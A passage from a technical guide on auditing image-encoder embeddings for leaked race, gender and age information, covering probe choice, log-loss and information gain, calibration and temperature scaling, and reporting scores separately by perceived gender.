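| CheXzero | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

An auditor using only k-NN would have concluded that five of the six models contained almost no information about race. Two-dimensional plots of the embeddings were just as misleading and showed no visible grouping by race, sex or age. k-NN is not always the weakest method, though. For sex in MedCLIP, it reached 0.71, compared with 0.59 for the linear probe and 0.94 for the neural network.

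Some of the gap between the linear probe and the network may come from poor fitting rather than nonlinear information. Sourget and colleagues tuned only the learning rate for the linear probe, and its score of 0.45, below chance, is odd for embeddings from which a network gets 0.70. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of nonlinear information, in which a network could still recover gender from a model trained to hide it from linear classifiers.

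Because no single probe is best in every case, some recent audits run several and report the strongest result. In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) do this for embeddings of voices, eye movements, typing and gait. They train logistic regression, two methods based on decision trees and a neural network, and call the best result a "best-effort estimate" of what can be recovered. The best probe should be chosen on validation data, since the highest of four test scores is partly due to luck. The linear result is also worth reporting, because it is easier to reproduce and most published figures come from linear probes.

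### Does a strong probe learn the task itself?

A powerful probe trained on plenty of examples might work out the answer from almost any detailed description of the input, and we would learn little from its success about how the encoder organises information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this, using language models. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well only by recognising words and memorising their labels.

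Their linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real task is therefore weak evidence that the embeddings contain anything the linear probe missed. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout in the probe did not reliably improve selectivity.

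Photographs need a different control from words, because the same word appears in both training and test sentences but a photograph should not appear in both sets. If every image gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new images, so even a huge network will pass the control. The labels must instead depend on something that training and test images share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where a probe could succeed by using a state's position in the text. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position still predicts them. For UTKFace, one could shuffle the gender labels within each source collection, where the source is known. If the probe still beat the reference loss, it would be detecting the source and using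 its gender ratio.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for Hewitt and Liang's control task only memorises, which makes the task a poor match for real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the embeddings as well as the probe, so subtracting it does not isolate the probe's contribution.

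The objection has little bearing on privacy, because an attacker may use any probe, and the person in the photograph is no better off if the predictions owe more to the probe than to the encoder. The privacy risk depends on whether the predictions hold for new people. Selectivity matters more when someone claims that an encoder represents gender in a simple or prominent way, or does so more than another encoder. Such a claim should rest on a linear probe, ideally with a comparison run on the same architecture with random weights, which shows how much could be read without pretraining.

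### Zero-shot prompts are a different test

CLIP-style models can also classify images without a probe. The user writes a description for each class, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and the text encoder turns each into an embedding. The model predicts the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training images. It doesn't work for image encoders without a matching text encoder, such as DINOv2.

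A zero-shot score measures how well the image embedding matches particular words, so a low score is poor evidence that the embedding lacks the information. Among FairFace images labelled White, Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP classified race correctly 58.3% of the time, while a linear probe on CLIP's features did so 93.4% of the time. For gender in the same images, the two methods were almost equally accurate, at 95.9% and 96.5%.

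Zero-shot results also depend on the list of classes. In another test, Radford and colleagues added crime-related and animal labels to FairFace's demographic ones, and CLIP assigned 35.0% of the images of children aged 3 to 9 to a crime-related or animal label. Adding "child" to the list cut this to 4.3%, although the images and their embeddings were unchanged. Published zero-shot and probe results should therefore be reported in separate columns.

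### Common failures and their symptoms

Duplicates across the split inflate the measured leakage, but most other mistakes reduce it, so a careless audit is more likely to underestimate leakage than to overestimate it. A test image may also have been in the encoder's pretraining data, which is less serious because the encoder was not trained on the dataset's labels. Radford and colleagues checked 35 datasets for such overlap and estimated that it raised accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on any of them.

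| Failure | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Test images or people also in the training set | Many test embeddings have an almost identical training neighbour; log-loss rises when linked images stay on one side of the split | Split by linked group |
| Unscaled features | Log-loss near the reference loss that drops sharply after standardising | Standardise with training statistics |
| Unconverged fit | A solver warning; more iterations still lower the training objective; two solvers disagree | Raise the iteration limit |
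| Range for λ too narrow | The best value is at one end | Extend the range |
| Dropout left on | The same image gives two different vectors | Switch to evaluation mode |
| Wrong layer | Unexpected vector length, or a poor score on a task with a known probe result | Reproduce a published result first |
| Labels in the wrong order | Log-loss no better than the reference for every attribute and encoder | Match rows by file name |

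## Scoring the probe with log-loss

Log-loss, the average penalty over the test images, can be written as a formula. With two classes, let $y_i$ be 1 if the annotator labelled image *i* "female" and 0 if the label is "male", and let $p_i$ be the probability the probe gave to "female". Over *n* test images, the log-loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

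For any one image, only one of the two terms in the bracket counts: the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label. The same rule covers any number of classes:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{y_i}(z_i)$$

This is the first term of the probe's training objective, now averaged over test images.

Unlike accuracy, log-loss is lower when there is more leakage. Raising *e* to the power of minus the log-loss gives the geometric mean of the probabilities the probe assigns to the recorded labels, which is easier to interpret. For example, a log-loss of 0.80 corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.45, and a log-loss of 0.11 to 0.90.

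The penalty for a single image has no upper limit. If the probe gives the recorded label a probability of one in a million, the penalty is 13.8, about the same as the total for 20 images at 0.50. If the probability is zero, the penalty is infinite. This is a problem for k-NN probes that use the share of neighbours in each class as the probability, since they give the recorded label zero whenever no neighbour has it. Software often replaces the zero with a tiny number, and the score then depends on the number chosen. Adding a small count to every class before computing the shares avoids zeros.

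### Reference loss and information gain

A log-loss of 0.80 would be poor for gender and good for race, so it needs something to be compared with. The reference loss is the log-loss of a predictor that gives every image the same probabilities, equal to the shares of the classes. If class *k* makes up a share $f_k$ of the test labels, then

$$L_{\text{ref}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k \ln f_k$$

This is the entropy of the labels. When all *K* classes are equally common, it equals ln *K*, which is 0.693 for two genders, 1.609 for UTKFace's five race classes and 1.946 for FairFace's seven.

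These uniform values are only a rough guide, and the reference losses must use the real class proportions. *FairNVT* uses two age classes, but the larger one contains 64% of the UTKFace images and 77% of the CelebA images, so the reference losses are 0.653 and 0.539 rather than 0.693. The difference is much larger for MIAP's age labels, 86% of which are "middle", because the reference loss is 0.48 and ln 3 is 1.10. An auditor who used ln 3 would report a gain of 0.62 for a probe that had learned nothing from the embeddings.

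The class shares used for the reference loss should come from the test images that remain after all filtering. Predicting these shares for every image gives the lowest loss of any constant prediction on that set, so the comparison doesn't exaggerate the probe's improvement. Scores split by perceived gender need a separate reference loss for each group.

Information gain is the reference loss minus the probe's log-loss. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. Suppose a race probe has a log-loss of 0.80 on seven nearly balanced classes. Treating the classes as equally common gives a reference loss of ln 7, or 1.946, so the gain is about 1.15 nats (1.65 bits), which is 59% of the reference loss. Using FairFace's actual race shares lowers the reference loss to 1.93 and the gain to 1.13 nats, which is still 59%. The embedding reduces the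 uncertainty from about seven equally likely categories to the equivalent of 2.2, because *e* to the power of 0.80 is 2.2.

The documentation for scikit-learn's *d2_log_loss_score* describes this percentage as the fraction of log-loss explained. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that always outputs the class shares, and negative for one that does worse. A report that compares attributes needs both the fraction and the gain, because they can rank probes differently. A gender probe with a gain of 0.60 nats has removed 87% of the uncertainty about gender. The race probe above removed only 59% of the uncertainty about race, but its gain is almost twice as large in nats because there was more uncertainty about race to begin with.

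### Why the gain is a lower bound

The gain cannot exceed the mutual information between embedding and label, which is the total reduction in uncertainty about the label that the embedding makes possible. To see why, let *Z* be the embedding and *Y* the label. Let π(*y*|*z*) be the true probability of label *y* among images with embedding *z*, and let *p*(*y*|*z*) be the probe's probability. For any single image,

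$$-\ln p(y|z) = -\ln \pi(y|z) + \ln\frac{\pi(y|z)}{p(y|z)}$$

Averaging over all images of the kind being tested gives

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\ln p(Y|Z)]}_{\text{expected log-loss}} = \underbrace{H(Y|Z)}_{\text{conditional entropy}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)\right]}_{\text{divergence}}$$

The conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains even with perfect use of the embedding. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra loss from using the probe's probabilities instead of the true ones. It equals minus the sum of π ln(*p*/π) over the classes, and it is never negative. Since ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, that sum is at most the sum of *p* − π, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

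Mutual information is *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*Z*), and *H*(*Y*) is the reference loss. Subtracting the expected log-loss from the reference loss therefore gives

$$L_{\text{ref}} - \mathbb{E}[-\ln p(Y|Z)] = I(Y;Z) - \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)\right] \le I(Y;Z)$$

A gain of 1.15 nats thus means that the embedding contains at least 1.15 nats of information about the recorded race label. A high log-loss, and so a gain near zero, does not prove that the information is absent. The embedding may contain very little, or the divergence may be large because the probe was too simple, badly trained or overconfident.

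The bound applies to the expected loss on new images, so the training loss can't be used in its place. With few enough training images, a linear probe can reach a training loss near zero even on random labels. The average loss on test images is an estimate of the expected loss. If the per-image losses have a standard deviation of 1 nat, the standard error on FairFace's 10,954 validation images is about 0.01 nats.

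Wrong labels raise the conditional entropy, so they limit how low the log-loss can go even with a perfect probe.

### Usable information

An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information for anyone with unlimited computing power, but only the plain text is of use to an ordinary reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to argue for a measure that depends on who is trying to make the prediction. They start with a family of allowed predictors, $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes. The usable information is

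$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = \min_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln f[\varnothing](Y)\right] - \min_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln f[Z](Y)\right]$$

The first term is the lowest loss the family can reach without the embedding, and the second is the lowest it can reach with it. The exact definition replaces each minimum with an infimum, in case no single predictor attains it. For logistic regression, the first term equals the reference loss because the constants can reproduce the class shares. If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

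The gain from a linear probe is a loose lower bound on everything the embedding contains, but it can be a good estimate of what linear probes can extract. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information from data typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The guarantee is looser for richer families of probes, and it assumes that the logarithms of the predicted probabilities stay within fixed limits.

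Under this definition, an embedding can have more usable information about gender than the photograph it came from, because a good encoder rearranges the pixels' information into a form that simple classifiers can use. The embedding's mutual information with the gender label can't exceed the photograph's, since no calculation on the photograph can increase it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can also have high total information about a label but low usable information. This could explain embeddings like BioViL's in the chest X-ray comparison, where a small neural network could predict race but a linear probe could not.

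A leakage figure should therefore be reported with the family of probes used to measure it. Xu and colleagues showed the danger of relying on one family. They trained features to hide a sensitive attribute from one type of neural network, then tried to recover the attribute with other types. On three datasets common in fairness research, the features usually hid the attribute from the type they were trained against but leaked more to the others.

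Usable information can also be computed for a single example, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out. The gain for one image is the penalty without the embedding minus the penalty with it. In the market-stall example, the probe gave "female" a probability of 0.90. With equally common classes, the gain is 0.693 − 0.105, or about 0.59 nats, if the recorded label is "female". If the label is "male", the gain is −1.61 nats, so ignoring the embedding would have been better for that image. The images with the most negative gains are worth checking for labelling mistakes and misleading backgrounds.

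The average for the best predictor in a family cannot be negative, because a linear probe can always set its weights to zero and output the class shares. A negative average on test data therefore indicates a bad fit, not an unusually private encoder.

### Description length

Two encoders can have the same final log-loss even though one needed 500 labelled photographs to reach it and the other needed 50,000. The first is the greater privacy risk if attackers have few labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for this difference by treating the probe as a way to compress labels.

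Suppose Alice has both the embeddings and the labels, Bob has only the embeddings, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe, sending each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to that label. The total is the average log-loss in bits multiplied by the number of images. But Bob doesn't start with the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

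Voita and Titov count that cost in two ways. Their variational code describes the probe's weights explicitly, with fewer bits for weights that need less precision. Their online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a first small block of labels at log₂ *K* bits each, and both sides train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats. Suppose there are *B* blocks, the first with *m* images, and let $q_b$ be the probe trained on all the blocks before block *b*. The total length is then

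$$L_{\text{online}} = m\log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B}\;\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{block }b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_b(y_i \mid z_i)}$$

On FairFace's 86,744 training images, their schedule would begin with 0.1% of the data, or 87 images, and roughly double each time. It would take ten probes, the last trained on half the images to encode the labels of the other half. Without a probe, sending the race labels at 2.81 bits each would take about 244,000 bits. The probes would reduce this total much more if they could predict race from an encoder's embeddings after a few hundred examples than if they needed tens of thousands.

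Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, a language model, using the part-of-speech task and random control labels that Hewitt and Liang had introduced. In ELMo's lowest layer, their probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the online code was much longer for the random labels (302,000 bits) than for the real ones (173,000 bits), because the probe had to memorise a great deal to predict the random ones. The ranking of layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed. Layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31% with one seed, but they scored 97.38% and 97.48% with another, whereas the layers differed clearly in code length.

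This is strong evidence that description length can reveal differences that don't show up in accuracy, though all of it comes from text. The two codes gave similar results for ELMo, but Voita and Titov mention earlier work on small images where the variational code compressed much worse than the online code. The online code is therefore safer for photographs, and it only requires training the ordinary probe several times. Plain log-loss should remain the main score, since a well-resourced attacker can collect as many labels as needed.

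### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC

Most leakage studies report accuracy, balanced accuracy or AUC instead of log-loss. Accuracy is the share of test images for which the probe gives the recorded class the highest probability. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. AUC depends only on how the probabilities rank the images.

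| Measure | Depends on | Value without information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The most probable class | Share of the largest class | Can miss information about rare classes |
| Balanced accuracy | The most probable class, averaged by recorded class | 1 divided by the number of classes | Depends on the decision threshold |
| AUC | The order of the probabilities | 0.5 | Not affected by overconfidence; needs averaging when there are more than two classes |
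| Log-loss | The probability of the recorded label | Reference loss | Mixes leakage with poor calibration |

Accuracy can miss information that log-loss detects. Suppose 10% of the people in a test set are "older". The probe gives "older" a probability of 0.40 for a fifth of the images and 0.025 for the rest, and both probabilities match how often the people in those images are older. Because neither exceeds 0.5, the probe always predicts "not older". Its accuracy is 90% and its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as if it had ignored the embeddings. But its log-loss is 0.228 against a reference loss of 0.325, so the embeddings remove at least about 30% of the uncertainty about who is older. AUC also detects this information, with a value of 0.83.

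Lowering the threshold for predicting "older" from 0.50 to 0.10 would raise the same probe's balanced accuracy from 0.50 to 0.83. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains why the threshold matters. It calls a measure proper if, on average, no wrong probabilities can score better than the correct ones, and strictly proper if only the correct ones get the best score. Log-loss is strictly proper. For two classes, accuracy meets the weaker condition only at a threshold of 0.50, and balanced accuracy only at a threshold equal to the class share.

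AUC stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would make them useless for deciding on surgery but leave its AUC unchanged. This is partly a strength when measuring leakage, since an embedding does not become more private when the probe's probabilities are badly scaled.

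The choice of measure also affects how to read published audits. *FairNVT* reports both accuracy and balanced accuracy for its attacker, which is sensible because always choosing the larger age class in CelebA would be 77% accurate. Liu and colleagues sampled equal numbers of patients from five recorded race groups, so chance accuracy is 0.20 and the reference loss would be 1.609. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, a study of chest X-ray embeddings, Askari and Golnari (2026) compute an AUC for each class against all the others and average them. None of these figures can be converted to a log-loss without the individual probabilities.

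Log-loss is the best main score for leakage because it uses the full predicted probability, works for any number of classes, and its gain over a baseline has a known relation to mutual information. Accuracy is also worth reporting, partly because readers understand it immediately and partly because a large disagreement between the two scores usually means the probe is overconfident.

### How overconfidence hides leakage

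Imagine two gender probes that make exactly the same predictions on a balanced test set and are both right 90% of the time. The first always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.90, so its log-loss is

$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.325$$

The second always gives its chosen class 0.999. It pays almost nothing when it is right but 6.91 when it is wrong:

$$-0.9\ln 0.999 - 0.1\ln 0.001 = 0.692$$

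The reference loss is 0.693, so by log-loss the second probe is almost at chance. If its confidence were 0.9999, its loss would be 0.921, much worse than chance. The embeddings are the same in both cases, and an attacker would still guess the same people's gender correctly. An auditor who saw only the second probe's log-loss could declare the encoder safe even though it leaks gender.

The probes differ in calibration. A probe is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use a standard result that splits log-loss into calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the probabilities. Both probes have a refinement error of 0.325, but the second also has a calibration error of 0.367,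 which cancels nearly all of its gain.

The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, is also strictly proper but penalizes overconfidence far less. The first probe would score 0.090 and the second 0.100, compared with 0.25 for always guessing 0.50. The Brier score is a useful check on a suspicious log-loss, though it doesn't measure information in nats or bits.

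Neural-network probes are especially likely to be overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further just by becoming more certain. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues observed this in a network trained to sort small photographs into 100 classes (*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017). Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test log-loss rose.

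Linear probes have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that logistic regression without regularisation is overconfident even when the data follow a logistic model exactly. When there are many more training images than dimensions, the excess confidence is roughly proportional to the ratio of dimensions to images. With FairFace's full training set, that ratio is below 0.01 for 768-dimensional embeddings and 2.7 times as large for 2,048-dimensional ones, so unregularised probes would understate leakage more for the wider encoder. Regularisation generally reduces the effect, but Bai and colleagues caution that the strength that gives the best accuracy may not give the best calibration.

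### Temperature scaling

The usual repair is to divide all of the probe's raw scores by one number, the temperature *T*, before applying the softmax:

$$p_k(z;T) = \frac{\exp(s_k(z)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j(z)/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them apart. With the probe's weights fixed, we choose the *T* that gives the lowest log-loss on held-out labelled images, then use it to score the test images. In the example, the overconfident probe's two raw scores differ by 6.91. A temperature of 3.14 reduces the difference to 2.20, which lowers the higher probability from 0.999 to 0.90 and the log-loss from 0.692 to 0.325.

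Dividing the logits by a positive number *T* keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy does not change. For a linear probe, this is the same as dividing every weight and constant by *T*. The result is still a linear probe, and its gain is still a lower bound on the mutual information.

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 19 combinations of model and dataset. They grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For one network on the 100-class photographs, temperature scaling cut the gap from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points. A more flexible correction with a weight for every pair of classes overfitted the held-out images, so it increased the gap to 25.5 points.

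The held-out images must be separate from the test images, since fitting *T* to the test images would make the test loss look too good. Guo and colleagues allow reusing the validation set from tuning, which is reasonable when only one more number is being fitted. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, recommend fresh data. They also point out that if the probe makes no mistakes on the held-out images, the best temperature is zero, which makes the scaled probe completely certain of every answer. This could happen with a very accurate gender probe and a few hundred images. Requiring *T* to be at least 1 prevents this, because the scaled probe can then never be more confident than the original. Outside this case, *T* has a single best value that any standard optimiser will find. Scikit-learn's calibration function now includes temperature scaling as an option.

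Temperature scaling cannot correct a probe that consistently gives one class too much probability. A very high temperature moves the probabilities towards equal shares for all classes rather than the actual class shares. On MIAP's age labels, a useless probe could therefore still have a log-loss far above the reference after scaling. Berta and colleagues point out that unbalanced classes need an additional constant. Fitting one for each class as well as *T* adds only a few parameters, though the fit will be less certain for a class as small as "older".

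Scaling also affects how to choose the regularisation strength λ. Berta and colleagues show that, even for logistic regression, the λ with the lowest calibration error differs from the one with the lowest refinement error, so choosing λ by validation log-loss before scaling is a compromise between the two. If the audit will scale the probabilities anyway, it is better to fit *T* for each λ and choose the λ with the lowest validation log-loss after scaling. Berta and colleagues tested the equivalent rule for choosing when to stop training on 196 tabular datasets. It helped on most of the larger ones, but the results were noisier on small or easy ones.

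### What to report

A usable report specifies the encoder, the vector, the dataset and its filters, and the family of probes. For each attribute, it also gives the class shares in the test set, the reference loss, the log-loss and the gain. It should state the unit, because 1.15 bits is almost a third less than 1.15 nats, and papers in the description-length tradition use bits while most software uses nats. Accuracy and the share of the largest class should appear next to the gain. The report should include the log-loss both before and after scaling, since the difference estimates the calibration error. If the difference is large, comparisons with studies that did not scale may be misleading.

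The spread over random seeds shows how much the result depends on chance in training. Askari and Golnari give the mean and standard deviation over three seeds for their main results, and each seed changes both the patient split and the starting weights. A regularised linear probe reaches the same solution from any starting weights, so each seed should instead select a different sample of training images, with linked images kept together. Three runs give only a rough standard deviation, and linear probes on stored embeddings take little compute, so ten runs is a reasonable number.

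The spread of scores across seeds on a fixed test set doesn't include the uncertainty from having a limited number of test images. Van Calster and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by resampling the test cases 1,000 times with replacement and recomputing each measure, and the same method works for log-loss. If some people appear in several images, the resampling should draw people rather than single images. To compare two encoders, one should subtract their log-losses image by image and resample the differences. Images with a high loss under one encoder tend to have a high loss under the other, so the differences usually vary much less than the two scores do separately, and the comparison can detect a smaller gap in leakage.

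## Splitting the score by perceived gender

Suppose a race probe has a log-loss of 0.80 on a test set with equal numbers of people perceived as women and as men. The loss could be 0.80 for both groups, or 0.60 for women and 1.00 for men. In the second case, the geometric mean of the probabilities the probe assigns to the recorded race is 0.55 for women and 0.37 for men, so the probe reads race more easily from women's embeddings. The overall average is 0.80 in both cases, and would still be 0.80 if the two groups' losses were swapped, so it doesn't show whether the groups differ or which has the lower loss.

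Disaggregation means reporting the score separately for each group. It takes almost no extra work here, because the probe has already produced a penalty for every test image.

### Gender Shades and later audits

The best-known example of disaggregation in computer vision is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a test of commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and populations with mostly dark or mostly light skin, because existing test sets included few darker-skinned women. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which Buolamwini and Gebru grouped into "lighter" and "darker". The gender labels came from names, titles and appearance.

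In April and May 2017, they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The error rates were:

| Classifier | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker women made up 21% of the test set but at least 61% of each product's errors. Splitting by gender alone would have hidden much of this, since Microsoft's error rate for all women was 10.7%. The European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru also analyzed the South African photographs separately, where image quality was high and both skin groups were present. Error rates there were still 23.8% to 36.0% for darker women and at most 1.6% for lighter men. Within months, all three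 companies released new versions that made far fewer errors on darker women.

The gap between women and men is less consistent in later audits. Krishnan and colleagues trained five networks to classify gender in FairFace, and all five did worst on Black women, with an average accuracy of 75%. However, one network was more accurate for men in every race, while two others were more accurate for women in every race except Black. In *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems*, Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues (2025) tested 266 combinations of model, training loss and dataset, and found that the same model could favour men on one gender-balanced set of photographs of well-known people and women on another.

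For age, the results more consistently show larger errors for women. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tests age-estimation software for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its August 2025 results, 28 of 33 algorithms had a larger average error for women than for men among people aged 18 to 30 in immigration-office photographs. NIST says the reasons are unknown. The gap may be shrinking. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms.

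These audits tested systems trained to predict gender or age, whereas a leakage audit tests embeddings from a more general-purpose encoder. The earlier results are a good reason to look for a gap, but they don't reliably indicate its size or direction, so each leakage audit has to measure both for its own encoder and dataset.

### One probe for everyone, or one per group

The standard procedure is to train one probe per attribute on everyone and choose its regularisation strength and temperature on validation images of everyone. After computing the penalty for each test image, we average the penalties separately for each perceived gender *g*:

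$$L_g = -\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ln p_{y_i}(z_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of test images in the group. The overall log-loss is the average of the two group losses, weighted by group size. This procedure shows how much someone could learn from women's embeddings and from men's by training one ordinary classifier and using it on everyone.

A linear probe uses the same weights for both groups, which can be a poor compromise. For example, beards may help predict men's ages but not women's. The group with more training images has more influence on the weights, so a higher loss for the other group doesn't necessarily mean its embeddings contain less information.

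Training a separate probe for each group shows how much a probe can read when it only has to work for that group. Both probes need the same number of training images, so 5,228 of FairFace's 45,986 training images of men should be dropped at random to match its 40,758 of women. If the gap disappears with separate probes, the compromise of using one probe for both groups probably caused it. If it remains, the likely causes are the embeddings, the photographs or the labels.

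An attacker could also realistically use separate probes, by first predicting a person's gender and then applying the matching race or age probe. A single probe is still the better default because it is simpler and uses all the training data. When the gap is large, separate probes are a useful follow-up for race and age, but not for gender, because a gender probe trained only on women would have just one class to learn.

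Calibration can also create a gap, since a single temperature fitted to both groups together may leave the probe overconfident for one and underconfident for the other. To check this, we can fit a separate temperature for each group on the validation images and see whether the gap on the test images shrinks.

### Race and age: comparing gains

Women and men in a test set may have different mixes of races or ages, so each group needs its own reference loss. If class *k* makes up a share $f_{k|g}$ of group *g*, the group's information gain is

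$$G_g = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_{k|g}\ln f_{k|g} - L_g$$

Suppose an age probe has two classes, under 40 and 40 or over. In the test set, 80% of the women are under 40, while the men are evenly divided. The probe recovers more information about men's ages, even though its log-loss is higher for men (0.45) than for women (0.40). The reference losses are 0.69 for men and 0.50 for women, so the probe removes 0.24 nats, or 35%, of the uncertainty about men's ages and 0.10 nats, or 20%, of the uncertainty about women's.

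In FairFace, the reference losses for race are much closer, at 1.92 nats for women and 1.94 for men, based on Krishnan and colleagues' counts for the validation images. Using a single reference loss for both would change the gap by less than 0.02 nats, which matters only if the gap is small.

The group gains measure how much information the embedding gives about race or age beyond what gender gives. Their average, weighted by group size, equals the overall gain minus the mutual information between gender and the attribute. For race in FairFace, this mutual information is only 0.006 nats. Because of the subtraction, a probe that always outputs the overall class shares can have a slightly negative gain in both groups, even though its overall gain is zero.

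The gain still doesn't adjust for how hard each class is to recognise. In FairFace, Middle Eastern faces are nearly twice as common among the men as among the women. If that class is unusually hard for a probe to recognise, the score for men will be worse even if the probe does equally well on women and men of each race.

Age has the same problem. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that an unbalanced test set can give unrepresentative results, because errors vary so much with age. One algorithm estimated that 2% of 14-year-olds and 30% of 20-year-olds were 25 or older. A useful check is to compute the loss for each class within each gender, then average these losses using the same class weights for women and men.

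### Gender: the base-rate trap

Imagine a gender probe trained and tested on data with 60% men. If it learns nothing from the embeddings, its best strategy is to give every image a probability of 0.60 for "male" and 0.40 for "female". Its log-loss is then

$$L_{\text{men}} = -\ln 0.60 = 0.511 \qquad L_{\text{women}} = -\ln 0.40 = 0.916$$

The gap of 0.405 between men's and women's scores equals ln(0.60/0.40), the log ratio of a 60:40 gender split, and would be the same if every embedding were random noise. It therefore doesn't show that the encoder reveals men's gender far more clearly than women's, though an auditor might read it that way. Krishnan and colleagues' UTKFace subset is close to this split.

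The problem also affects probes that have learned something. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a well-calibrated probe assigns to "male" are

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{male}\mid z)}{p(\text{female}\mid z)} = \ln\frac{p(z\mid \text{male})}{p(z\mid \text{female})} + \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40}$$

The first term on the right is the evidence from the embedding, and the second comes from the class shares. Suppose the evidence favours the recorded gender by nine to one for every person. With equal numbers of women and men, the probe would assign every correct label a probability of 0.90, for a loss of 0.105. With 60% men, it would assign 0.931 to men's correct labels and 0.857 to women's, for losses of 0.071 and 0.154. Women's loss would be more than twice men's, although the embeddings are equally informative about both.

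The usual fix is to weight the training images so that both genders count equally. Each image's weight is 0.5 divided by its gender's share of the training set. With 6,000 men and 4,000 women, this gives 0.83 for men and 1.25 for women. Setting *class_weight* to "balanced" in scikit-learn applies these weights. A probe that learns nothing then gives each label a probability of 0.50 and has a loss of 0.693 on both groups. Randomly dropping men until the numbers are equal also works, but it would discard 2,000 images.

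The validation images need the same weights, or the regularisation strength and temperature chosen on them could again favour the larger group. The test images can keep their original proportions, because we average the loss within each group separately. For the overall score, an auditor can use the unweighted probe with its usual reference loss, or average the weighted probe's two group losses and compare the result with 0.693.

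A similar problem can arise with race. Because the embedding reveals gender, a probe can learn that most Middle Eastern faces in FairFace's training set are male and give the Middle Eastern label a lower probability for women. Weighting every combination of race and gender equally during training removes this effect, but it gives a few images in rare combinations more influence.

### What a gap in the gender score means

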